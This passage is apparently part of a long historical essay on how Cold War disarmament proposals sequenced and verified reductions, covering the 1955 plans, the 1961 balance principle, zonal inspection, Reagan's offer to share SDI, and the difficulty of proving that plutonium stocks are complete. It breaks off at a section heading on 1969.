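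The two sides still disagreed about how one stage would lead to the next. Washington feared cheating, so under the Western plan inspectors would be in position before each stage began, and the next stage would not start until they had reported. Moscow feared stalling, so under the Soviet plan inspectors would take up their positions as each stage began, and the stages would follow a fixed schedule.

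The Soviet proposals had other drawbacks for the West. They allowed only a year for each stage and required the closure of all foreign bases in 1956 and 1957. The Soviet Union would also have kept its veto over the punishment of violators.

In them, the Soviet government now admitted that a country could hide a nuclear stockpile from inspectors. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told his allies the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." His government proposed posting observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could warn of a surprise attack. It hoped that growing trust would make fuller inspection either acceptable or unnecessary. But the schedule still ended with the elimination of all nuclear weapons, which, by the Soviet government's own account, nobody could confirm.

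### The American reservation

On 6 September 1955 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, announced a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the Geneva summit that July. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records that officials had warned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in August that Washington would neither withdraw nor reaffirm its earlier positions, many of which needed new study in light of its work on inspection.

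This official explanation has some merit. In another U.S. State Department record, from January 1955, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission says that complete disarmament was technically impossible, because no one could ever be sure that nuclear weapons had been eliminated. But he said this two months before the West put its plan to the subcommittee. The difficulty was as bad in March, when the United States supported the plan, as in September, when it no longer did.

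A less flattering explanation is that the United States did not want the disarmament it had proposed. On 30 December, according to a third U.S. State Department memorandum, Stassen told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that his group had come to think any substantial disarmament would be against the American interest. The group preferred to hold forces at about their present level, because the Soviet Union could reverse deeper cuts faster. Dulles replied that if this was the policy, they would have to think hard about how to present it publicly. The memorandum is strong evidence of what officials thought in December, but they may not have thought it in September.

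Washington may also not have had a policy. It began a general review of disarmament in March 1955 and did not finish until November 1956. Opinion inside the government was divided. In a letter to Stassen, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the UN, wrote that Stassen should have authority to lift the reservation, especially on conventional forces (Lodge, in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*).

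West Germany's imminent rearmament, which the Soviet Union wanted to prevent, complicated matters further. In July Bulganin added to the Soviet package a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller powers, while NATO was planning a German army of 500,000. The West therefore had a good reason to reject the Soviet package, but this did not justify shelving its own.

The unfinished review and the doubts about inspection probably explain the timing of the reservation. Stassen's remark in December matters more for the theory of matched cuts. He thought equal cuts were unequal if one side could undo them faster. A government can recall trained soldiers in a few months, and a dictatorship can do it without a public debate. The schedules of 1954 and 1955 counted only what each side held and left out what it could rebuild.

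The Soviet Union soon moved away from the linked schedule too. In March 1956 it proposed conventional cuts with no nuclear reductions, only limits on testing and on weapons stationed in Germany. Gromyko said that linking nuclear and conventional disarmament had been "a serious obstacle" to agreement. A Western delegate answered charges that the West had retreated by saying that Moscow had also dropped its view of 10 May that political settlements must come before large-scale disarmament (United Nations, 1956).

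Meanwhile, the two sides were moving closer to agreement on when inspection should start. The new Soviet draft would have set up the control organ a month before the first cuts. Under a plan reproduced in Hansard (1956), no cuts would begin until the control organ had reported that it was ready and an executive committee had accepted the report. The governments could probably have agreed on the timing of inspection for conventional forces, but by then they no longer agreed on what else the schedule should include.

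### Which weapons go first

In September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev proposed that all countries disarm completely within four years, keeping only police. Under his schedule, they would disband their armies in the second stage and destroy their nuclear weapons in the third. In June 1960 his government reversed the order. Countries would now begin by eliminating all nuclear delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles, aircraft, ships and guns that carry nuclear weapons, and closing every foreign base.

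Both versions had the same end point, but Clemens and Griffiths point out that either would have radically altered the military balance on the way. The side with more nuclear weapons would dominate the middle of the transition if armies were given up first, and the side with more soldiers would dominate it if missiles and bombers were given up first. Under the second order, the United States would also have lost its bases in Europe. The Soviet Union presented the switch to that order partly as a concession, since France had suggested starting with delivery vehicles.

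### The balance principle

In 1961 John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, negotiated general principles for disarmament with the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin. On 20 September the two governments sent the UN a list of eight. The fifth principle in the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), the *balance principle*, is that governments should balance all disarmament measures so that "at no stage" could any state or group of states "gain military advantage", and everyone is equally secure.

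This was a sensible standard, and neither sequence proposed in 1946 could have met it. But "advantage" can mean several things. If the leader starts with four times as many missiles and both sides cut theirs by 30 per cent, the leader can say nobody has gained, because the ratio is unchanged, while the follower can say the leader has kept its advantage and that equal security requires equal numbers. The governments agreed on the principle without choosing between these readings.

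The joint principles also combined the two sides' rules for moving between stages. Each stage would have a time limit, as Moscow wanted, but the next would begin only after a review and a decision that everyone had carried out and verified the previous one, as Washington wanted. Zorin had pressed for more in June, asking why, if the Americans would accept time limits for particular measures, they could not add them up and set a limit for the whole programme (U.S. State Department, *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions*). It was a fair question, and the joint principles do not fully answer it. A deadline can pass before a review is finished, and the parties then need to know whether to go on or wait.

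### Weapons destroyed and weapons kept

The most serious disagreement in 1961 was over what inspectors could check, and the two governments left out the sentence that dealt with it. The Americans wanted inspectors to confirm both that each side had made the agreed cuts and that its remaining forces did not exceed the agreed level. Zorin would accept inspection only of the cuts, which in Soviet terms meant control over disarmament but not over armaments.

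Suppose a country declares 1,000 missiles and promises to destroy 300, and inspectors watch it do so. If they may not look at the rest, they cannot tell whether the country has 700 left or 1,200, so they cannot know whether the balance principle holds.

The Soviet Union raised the familiar objection that counting weapons also reveals where they are. The objection was especially strong in September 1961 because American intelligence had just concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Inspections of those launchers would have given American bomber crews the locations of most of the Soviet force that could reach the United States.

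McCloy and his colleague Arthur Dean advised Washington to drop the sentence. In a cable to Kennedy (McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*), they argued that refusing would look like a pretext, since Moscow had accepted the rest of the American draft. They said the omission would not prejudice the American position and that McCloy could restate that position in a letter to Zorin, which he did on the same day as the joint statement. They also warned that people might think the agreement meant more than it did.

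### The two drafts of 1962

An eighteen-nation committee met in Geneva in March 1962 to turn the principles into a treaty. The Soviet Union submitted a draft on 15 March. On 18 April the United States submitted an outline, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published in May as *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). The table includes the main changes that the Soviet Union offered between July and September.

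| | American outline | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I | Three years. Cut nuclear delivery vehicles and other major weapons by 30 per cent. Reduce American and Soviet forces to 2.1 million men each. | Destroy all nuclear delivery vehicles, later changed to all but a small agreed number of missiles. Close all foreign bases. Cut conventional weapons by 30 per cent. Reduce forces to 1.7 million men each, later 1.9 million. |
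| Stage II | Three years. Cut the same weapons by another 35 per cent of the original number. Halve the remaining forces. | Destroy all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any remaining missiles by the end of the stage. Cut conventional weapons by another 35 per cent. |
| Stage III | A period still to be agreed. Eliminate the last 35 per cent, keeping what is needed for internal order and a UN force. | Eliminate the remaining weapons and forces, keeping police. |
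| Total time | Six years plus the third stage | Four years, later five |
| Inspection of weapons kept | Yes, in a growing number of zones | Not until disarmament is complete |

The American outline would have kept the leader ahead in missiles and bombers by the same ratio for at least six years, whereas the original Soviet draft would have eliminated all of its missiles and bombers in the first stage, while both sides still had well over a million soldiers. Each government could cite the balance principle to defend its own plan and to object to the other's.

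In September Gromyko offered what became known as the *nuclear umbrella*. The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep a strictly limited number of intercontinental missiles on their own territory until the end of Stage II, along with missiles for defence. This was the most promising idea in either draft. Each side could still retaliate if the agreement collapsed midway. If the numbers were equal, the follower would also gain, since the leader would have scrapped far more missiles to reach them. The Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin then refused to discuss details until the West had accepted the idea in principle, but the West wanted to know how many missiles each side could keep, and who would check, before accepting anything.

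The rule for moving from one stage to the next also remained unsettled. The Soviet draft again required a decision that each stage was complete, but kept a timetable for the whole programme. The Americans were still amending their own procedure in November, according to the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962).

### Inspection by zones

Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, proposed a way to inspect retained weapons without revealing them all at once, and the Americans put a version of it into their outline. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each contained, without saying where they were. The other side would then pick a zone, ideally at random, and inspectors would check everything in it. That zone would stay open to inspection, and the other side would pick more zones as disarmament advanced.

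The scheme works a little like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. A government that doesn't know which zone its rival will pick has a reason to spread its important sites evenly. It also reveals only part of its territory at each step, so if the agreement collapses early, most of its sites are still secret.

Suppose a country has *n* zones and hides weapons in *r* of them, and inspectors open *k* zones at random. If they always find what is in an open zone, the chance that they catch the country is

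1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten zones, three of them hiding weapons, and three inspections, there are 120 possible selections, and 35 of them miss every hidden weapon. The chance of detection is 1 − 35/120, or about 71 per cent.

| Zones opened, out of ten | Weapons hidden in one zone | In two zones | In three zones | In five zones |
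|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Three | 30% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| Five | 50% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |

Random inspection is likely to catch a large, scattered violation but can easily miss a small one in a single place. If inspectors find only half of what is in a zone, the 30 per cent chance in the second row falls to 15. Missing a small violation matters less early on, when both sides still have hundreds of missiles and twenty hidden ones would change little. Twenty would matter a great deal at the end, but by then the inspectors would have opened every zone. The scheme therefore matches inspection to risk fairly well, provided nobody can move weapons out of a zone between its selection and the inspectors' arrival.

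Moscow rejected zonal inspection as espionage because it put inspection before disarmament. A country with a hundred missile bases spread evenly over ten zones reveals ten of them when the other side inspects one zone. A country with four bases might reveal one or two, which is a much larger share of its deterrent. Drawing the zones carefully does not solve this, because four bases cannot be spread evenly over ten zones. The method was therefore least acceptable to the weaker side, whose consent it was supposed to win.

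### Graduated unilateral steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood suggested doing without an agreed schedule. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he argued that one side should announce a small concession, carry it out on the stated date whether or not the other side had promised anything, and invite a response. If the other side responded, the next concession could be larger. If it did not, the first side could keep taking small steps for a while. The first side would keep its ability to retaliate throughout. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction.

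The idea avoids the argument over who goes first because one side volunteers. It also makes the volunteer more credible, since the rival sees a completed action instead of a promise to act later. Bargaining theorists later took up the harder question of whether many small steps can add up to a large one.

In 1963 Kennedy did something like what Osgood recommended. In a speech on 10 June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet government soon stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hot line". On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. The sociologist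 Amitai Etzioni later used these months to test Osgood's theory, and thought they largely supported it.

The evidence that Kennedy's speech led to these agreements is weaker than it looks. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, told senators in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962) that the United States had formally proposed the same limited test ban on 27 August 1962. The ban did not require inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union had endorsed a direct link between governments that July. Both agreements were therefore available before the speech, and the missile crisis of October 1962 had given both sides a strong reason to conclude them. The speech may have prompted them to act, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis.

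The concessions also gave up little. Nobody destroyed a weapon in 1963, and a pause in testing suited the leader. Foster told the senators that unlimited testing would let the Soviet Union catch up in areas where it was behind. The Soviet Union had already tried a unilateral step in 1958, when it suspended its tests. Britain and the United States later did the same, but Moscow ended the moratorium by resuming testing on 1 September 1961. Osgood's method can probably improve the atmosphere for a bargain, but the events of 1963 don't show that it can get a leader to give up a decisive capability.

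### Why matched cuts worked in 1987 and 1991

Washington and Moscow eventually carried out large matched reductions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required them to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, set equal ceilings on long-range weapons and lowered those ceilings in three steps.

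| Time after START took effect | Missiles and bombers allowed to each side | Warheads allowed to each side, as the treaty counted them |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Five years | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Seven years | 1,600 | 6,000 |

In 1990 the United States declared 10,563 warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271, so equal ceilings, equal percentages and equal numbers destroyed would all have had much the same effect. The ambiguity in the balance principle therefore hardly mattered. Because of the intermediate ceilings, the two sides would also have been about equal if the reductions had collapsed after three or five years.

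Neither treaty required either side to give up the ability to retaliate. Each side kept thousands of warheads at every stage, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed the outcome of a war. The 1950s schedules, by contrast, ended at zero, where a small secret stock would have been most valuable. INF also went to zero, but only for one class of weapons, and each side had plenty of others.

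The governments also settled the dispute that McCloy had put aside in 1961, over whether inspectors could check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. Inspectors checked both, and the governments exchanged detailed data on their missiles. By then the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many on submarines, so it had much less to fear from revealing where some of its missiles were.

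Rough parity made it possible to design a matched schedule, but leaders also had to want one. Parity had existed for over a decade before the INF Treaty, and in that time the superpowers had agreed only to limit their arsenals, not to cut them deeply. Mikhail Gorbachev made a large difference because he wanted to reduce military spending and was willing to admit inspectors. He also accepted unequal cuts under the treaty, partly because the American missiles could hit the Soviet Union from Europe, while the Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States.

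### Matched cuts between unequal sides

Suppose the leader has 1,000 missiles and the follower 250. Each obvious rule for matching their cuts is hard for somebody to accept.

| Rule | After the first step | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages (30 per cent each) | 700 and 175 | The follower, because the leader still has four times as many |
| Equal numbers (200 each) | 800 and 50 | The follower, because its deterrent has almost gone |
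| Equal ceilings (250 each) | 250 and 250 | The leader, because only it has cut anything |

Unequal sides can still reach an agreement. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three fifths of the American or British level. It wanted to avoid a building race it expected to lose. It also received a concession outside the ratio that made its smaller fleet safer, because the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder. The arrangement lasted until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

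The Anglo-French memorandum was the same kind of trade, with Soviet divisions on one side and Western bombs on the other. The schedule linked a percentage of one reduction to a stage of the other, so nobody had to work out how many divisions a bomb was worth. But the last quarter of a nuclear arsenal is worth far more than the first, which the percentages don't reflect. A leader with 1,000 bombs can scrap 250 and still destroy any opponent, but scrapping the final 250 ends its advantage.

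A follower with none of the decisive weapons can't reduce them. It has to offer cuts to other forces or promise not to build the weapon. In 1955, the Soviet Union had a large army it could offer to cut. A follower without such an asset is offering mostly a promise, and the leader must again decide how much to destroy based on that promise.

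## 1983 to 1992: Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan wanted the United States to build a defence against ballistic missiles, and he said he would share it with the Soviet Union. The defence did not exist and nobody knew whether it would work, so the leader was the side offering mostly a promise.

Reagan announced the research in a television address on 23 March 1983, *The Strategic Defence Initiative* (1983), as "a new hope for our children in the 21st century". The programme, known as SDI, was meant to attack missiles in layers, first as they climbed, then as their warheads coasted through space, and finally as the warheads came down. Deploying it would have broken the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers had given up nationwide defences against long-range missiles.

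### Why a shield can look like a weapon

A country with a shield may be able to attack without much fear of retaliation. Suppose, for illustration, that each attacking missile that gets through destroys an average of 0.8 enemy missiles on the ground, and that a shield can stop 300 missiles.

| Missiles on each side at the start | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation that lands after a surprise attack, if neither side has a shield | 200 | 100 | 60 |
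| The same, if only the attacker has a shield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if both have one | 140 | 40 | 0 |
| Missiles that land if the side without a shield fires everything first | 700 | 200 | 0 |

With 1,000 missiles on each side, the shield is poor protection against an all-out attack, but it stops every missile that the victim of a surprise attack has left to fire back. An imperfect shield is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, which is what the Soviet government said it feared. Sharing the shield removes most, but not all, of this advantage.

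The same shield also stops a larger share of missiles as the arsenals shrink, and at 300 missiles it stops them all. A follower that cuts its missiles while the leader develops a shield therefore needs to know who will have the shield when few missiles are left.

### How the offer took shape

Reagan offered to share SDI with Mikhail Gorbachev when they met in Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

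By June 1986 Reagan had concluded that the Soviets "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage", according to guidance in his name reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He asked for a proposal to address this fear. Under this proposal, each side would continue its research and invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a system until they had agreed to reduce ballistic missiles, and deployment would then keep pace with the reductions. Once tests had shown that a system worked, its owner would share it.

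This was a fairly good offer to a follower, because the shield would have arrived while the follower still had missiles, but it did not last long. In a directive that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *NSDD 250*, Reagan recalled that he had wanted to formalise the offer in his next letter to Gorbachev, but that Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger had "correctly pointed out" that the commitment made little sense as first conceived. A country that received the shield while it still had missiles could study it and learn how to get past it. By October the promise to share had become conditional on eliminating ballistic missiles. The condition was probably militarily sound, but it meant that the leader would share only at the end of the sequence, when the follower would have little left to withhold.

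Reagan sent the letter on 25 July 1986 and described it to the UN General Assembly that September (*Reagan's Text*, Los Angeles Times). He proposed that both sides limit themselves for five years to the research and testing that the ABM Treaty allowed. A side that then wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer a plan for sharing it and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks on the plan failed, that side could deploy anyway, so the letter committed the United States to negotiate about sharing but not to reach an agreement. In notes on the letter, the White House insisted that SDI was "NOT a bargaining chip" and that any new agreement had to accommodate the American programme.

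Reagan's staff also had an estimate of when there would be something to share. It appears in a memorandum of 14 July in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron July 1986 (3)*, a folder from the files of Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff. According to the memorandum, only nuclear-armed interceptors, an older technology, could credibly be deployed in less than 13 to 15 years. The lasers and particle beams had to improve by a factor of roughly a million or more. At the space shuttle's prices, just putting a system into orbit would cost $150 billion to $300 billion.

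The memorandum also casts some doubt on whether the United States was the leader in missile defence. The United States led in technologies that nobody could yet use, but the Soviet Union already had nuclear-armed interceptors in service and could have deployed them across the country in two or three years. The United States would have needed six to nine years to do the same.

### Two ten-year schedules

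Gorbachev replied in September with a letter, held by the National Security Archive, asking both sides to observe the ABM Treaty strictly for up to 15 years and to keep their work on defences in laboratories. Reagan had offered seven years. At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, both leaders moved to ten years, and their schedules looked much alike. The State Department edition of *NSDD 250* sets out the texts.

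| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, to 1991 | Cut strategic arms by half | The same |
| Next five years, to 1996 | Eliminate the remaining ballistic missiles | Eliminate the remaining strategic arms, including bombers |
| Work on defences in the meantime | Research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty allowed | No testing of space-based parts outside laboratories |

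After ten years, with the missiles gone, the American text left either side free to deploy defences.

Reagan had a serious answer to the fear of a first strike. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records his offer to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of its defences in conjunction with eliminating ballistic missiles. He argued that neither side could gain from combining a shield with ballistic missiles if both had given the missiles up, and that bombers and cruise missiles were too slow for a surprise attack. Gorbachev asked what would happen if nuclear-armed bombers were still flying, and Reagan replied that they would have to go on to conventional weapons as well.

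Reagan said that once the missiles were eliminated, a shield would protect both countries against cheating and against the missiles of third countries. In his address of 13 October he compared it to keeping gas masks after the ban on poison gas. The idea is better than its reputation, because no inspector can prove that a country has hidden nothing, and a shield that both sides held would make a few hidden missiles much less dangerous. But the shield would have to be in place when the last declared missile was eliminated, which under both schedules was 1996. The July memorandum put the earliest credible deployment between 1999 and 2001, so each country would have spent at least three years with neither its missiles nor a shield.

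The summit failed because Gorbachev would not sign unless missile defence testing was confined to the "laboratory", and Reagan would not give up tests in space, which his lawyers believed the ABM Treaty allowed. The limit mattered because it affected where each side would stand if the deal collapsed, though people have often treated it as a detail. If the deal had collapsed in the eighth year, Soviet missiles might have been down to a few hundred. A United States that had been testing in space would then have been much closer to a working shield than one that had stayed in the laboratory, and the shield would have had far fewer missiles to stop. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Gorbachev telling Reagan that each side needed assurance against threatening new systems, "especially when they are reducing."

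He also said that SDI did not worry him militarily, because the Soviet Union would respond with something different and cheaper. A negotiator has reason to say this whether or not it is true. But the usual cheap response to a missile defence is to build more missiles than it can stop, and the treaty would have forbidden that.

The July memorandum suggests that both men exaggerated what was at stake, because little would have been ready to deploy in the eighth year wherever the tests had taken place. Reagan told Gorbachev that progress was so good the United States would not need ten years, but his own staff's papers contradict this. Matlock later argued that the laboratory limit would have done little harm to research at such an early stage.

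### The milk factories

At the end of the first day, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the promise to share seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not go to others.

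Gorbachev argued that a government that withheld dairy machinery would certainly withhold missile defence technology. This doesn't quite follow, because the export controls applied to a rival with thousands of warheads aimed at the United States, while Reagan was describing what he would do once the missiles had gone. Reagan also claimed a motive for sharing that did not apply to oil drills. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the next morning, he says the United States would share "out of our own self-interest", because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one.

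I think Gorbachev still had the stronger argument. The self-interest Reagan described would have been weakest after the Soviet missiles were gone, which is when it was needed most. By then the United States would already have had most of the safety it wanted, and it would have lost little except Soviet goodwill by keeping the shield to itself.

Export policy was also good evidence of how the officials who would have to carry out the promise might act. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, and there would be presidential elections in 1988, 1992 and 1996, all before the earliest date in the July memorandum. If each new administration had an 80 per cent chance of honouring the promise, the chance that all three would was 51 per cent. The agencies that refused to license drilling equipment would probably have remained, and SDI depended on sensors, computers and lasers, the kind of goods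 those agencies existed to keep from the Soviet military.

The United States could have answered Gorbachev's argument by selling the Soviets milk factories. It would have given up almost nothing by relaxing a few export controls on goods of little military use, and Gorbachev would have learned whether American policy could change. The offer to let Soviet observers watch tests was less useful for this purpose, because a government can demonstrate a technology without intending to share it.

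### What Washington wanted from the offer

Reagan's officials had their own uses for SDI. In June 1986, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan that the aim was to "lock in SDI" for later administrations by pairing a promise not to deploy it for five or six years with deep cuts in missiles. SDI would then become "a compliance mechanism that keeps the reductions going", because the Soviets would know that the United States could deploy it if they stopped cutting. This was a clever way to enforce a schedule, but it conflicted with sharing SDI, because deployment would be a much weaker threat if the Soviets had the shield too.

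Two days after the summit, National Security Council staff drew up talking points on SDI, according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. They described SDI as research into defences for "the U.S. and our allies" and credited it with bringing the Soviets to the negotiating table. Weinberger later opposed trading limits on SDI for cuts in missiles. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he reminds his colleagues that they had offered ten years without deployment, "plus sharing, and were scorned." He seems to have found the offer most useful after the Soviets refused it, as an argument against limiting SDI.

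Planning also came after the offer. Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a plan to eliminate ballistic missiles by 1996 only after he returned from Reykjavik, as Carlucci reminded him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The plan had to stay within the existing defence budget and not increase the risk to the United States.

On 4 December 1987, Congress restricted the sharing of technology from the programme. Section 223 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) prohibited any transfer to the Soviet Union (the current text names Russia and the other former Soviet states) unless the President certified, at least 15 days in advance, that the transfer was in the national interest and was for the purpose of maintaining peace. This restriction was looser than the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 because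 the President could lift it himself. Keeping Reagan's promise would therefore have depended on a president's willingness to certify the transfer.

### The comparison with 1946

Reagan himself made the comparison at Reykjavik, reminding Gorbachev of the American atomic offer after the war. According to the State Department record, he added that the United States "could have dictated to the whole world" at the time and had chosen not to. Gorbachev moved on to his next question. Andrei Gromyko, who had rejected the original offer and was by then the Soviet head of state, presumably remembered it differently.

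| | 1946 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader offered | To dispose of bombs it had, and to share control of atomic energy | To share the benefits of a defence it had not built |
| When the follower would receive it | At the last stage, with no date | After the missiles had gone, in ten years at the earliest |
| What the follower had to forgo first | The secrecy of its uranium, and its own bomb project | Half its strategic arms, then all its ballistic missiles |

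The 1986 offer was better in two respects. It set dates, and the United States would have destroyed its own ballistic missiles on the same schedule, so the Soviet Union would not have been disarming alone. It was worse in that the Soviets could not be sure the system would ever exist. If SDI had failed, the United States could have shared everything it had without giving them a working defence. Reagan also spoke sometimes of sharing the system and sometimes of sharing its "benefits", which could have meant designs, hardware, or only the protection of a system that Americans operated. If it meant only protection, the Soviet Union would have depended on Washington to keep the system running.

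Reagan very probably meant his offer. He privately ordered work on sharing the technology, when he had no audience to impress, and he repeated the offer even when it was not helping him in the negotiation. In *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the historian Lettow (2006) draws on declassified papers to argue that Reagan sincerely wanted to end the nuclear threat. But Gorbachev had to judge what the United States would do around the year 2000, and he could infer little about that from Reagan's sincerity in 1986. The National Security Archive (2006) concludes from both sides' documents that the agreement would have required "an exceptional level of trust".

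According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), Moscow stopped making missile cuts depend on an ABM agreement in September 1987. When it signed START in 1991, it declared that START would remain viable only if the ABM Treaty did. Under this more modest solution, Moscow relied on its own ability to stop reducing if the Americans built a shield, and no longer needed an American promise about sharing.

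### The joint system of 1992

In January 1991 the United States reduced SDI to a smaller system, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, which would stop a few missiles rather than a full Soviet attack. On 29 January 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced that his country was ready to help deploy a global defence. Lepingwell, in *A Russian Reversal on SDI*, calls this a radical departure from Soviet policy. A small shield threatened Russia's deterrent much less than the one Reagan had wanted, and Russia no longer regarded the United States as an enemy.

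Yeltsin and President George H. W. Bush took up the idea in Washington on 17 June. The Bush Library's *Joint United States-Russian Statement* (1992) records that they set up a high-level group to explore a shared early warning centre, cooperation on missile defence technology, and the legal changes that a joint system would need. This was a more sensible place to start than Reykjavik because neither country had to give up a weapon first. Two countries can also share warnings of missile launches without revealing the design of an interceptor, and each can see fairly quickly whether the other is sending the data.

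The group issued joint statements in July and September, which Leonard and Routh reprint in *Military Affairs*. By November three teams of experts were at work, according to Savelyev's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (1992). Savelyev thought the ABM Treaty was the main obstacle because it banned even the groundwork for a nationwide defence, and he wanted the two countries to abandon it. That would have been awkward for Moscow, which had made the treaty a condition of START only the year before.

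The talks then lapsed without producing a system, most likely because Bush lost the election that month. Bill Clinton's administration wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty. It closed down SDI in May 1993 and shifted most of the effort to defences against shorter-range missiles.

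## 1969 to 2019: showing that a capability has been given up

Reagan wanted a shield partly because inspectors might never find the last hidden missile. The same doubt affects any agreement that ends in disarmament, whatever the order of steps. A state that gives up a weapon has to convince its rivals that it has done so, or they have little reason to do what they promised in return.

A state that gives up a capability has to show that it destroyed what it declared, that it declared everything it had, and that it can't quickly start again. The destruction of declared weapons is the easiest to show, since inspectors can count the weapons and watch workers take them apart. Podvig, Diakov and colleagues (2017), in *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, call a declaration *correct* if what it lists is accurate and *complete* if it leaves out nothing significant. The *completeness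 problem* is that it's difficult to show nothing was held back, and inspectors can't solve it by examining more closely what the state has shown them.

### A small error in a large stock

The United States has published the most detailed accounts of any nuclear power, and they don't add up. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the government made or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium in that period and recorded the removal of 14.0 tonnes through tests, reactors, waste, decay and transfers. After a correction of 0.1 tonnes for classified transactions and rounding, 97.8 tonnes should have remained. The actual inventory was 95.4 tonnes, which is 2.4 tonnes less.

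The missing 2.4 tonnes are only about 2 per cent of the plutonium acquired, but they are enough for 300 bombs by the rough measure of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material and counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as one bomb's worth. Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, writes that a moderately sophisticated weapon could contain as little as 3 to 4 kilograms, so the missing plutonium could be enough for 600 to 800.

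The department thinks that much of the missing plutonium went out with the waste, in amounts the plants understated. It is very probably not in a secret vault. Britain, by contrast, had 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than its records said it should, according to figures collected by Acton. He expects even honest accounts to be uncertain by at least a few per cent of production, so a rival reading them can't tell an honest error from a hidden stock.

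If a state has produced a mass *M* of plutonium, its accounts are uncertain by a fraction *e*, and a bomb needs a mass *q*, then the accounts can't rule out *eM*/*q* hidden bombs. The table uses 8 kilograms for *q*.

| Plutonium produced | Bombs a 0.1% error could hide | Bombs a 1% error could hide | Bombs a 3% error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilograms | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 tonne | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
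| 10 tonnes | 1 | 13 | 38 |
| 100 tonnes | 13 | 125 | 375 |

To rule out even one hidden bomb today, the United States would need accounts of its bomb material accurate to about one part in 14,000. In 1946 it had at most nine bombs, so a 10 per cent error in accounting for the material in them would have hidden less than one bomb's worth. Material not yet in bombs would have added to that amount. It is therefore much easier for a leader to prove that it has disarmed if it offers to do so early.

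Inspectors can also check a declaration by examining the plants that made the material, a method called *nuclear archaeology*. Graphite from an old reactor's core can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) suggests a similar test for uranium plants, based on radiation damage to PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. Copying an AI model may leave no such traces.

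These methods measure how much material a state produced. It is harder to check how much the state has used up because, as Podvig and colleagues point out, most removals leave nothing to examine. For example, the United States reports that it used 3.4 tonnes of plutonium in war and tests, which nobody can now weigh. A state that wanted to secretly keep fifty bombs could declare its production honestly but exaggerate how much material it used in tests or discarded as waste.

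### The renunciation of 1969

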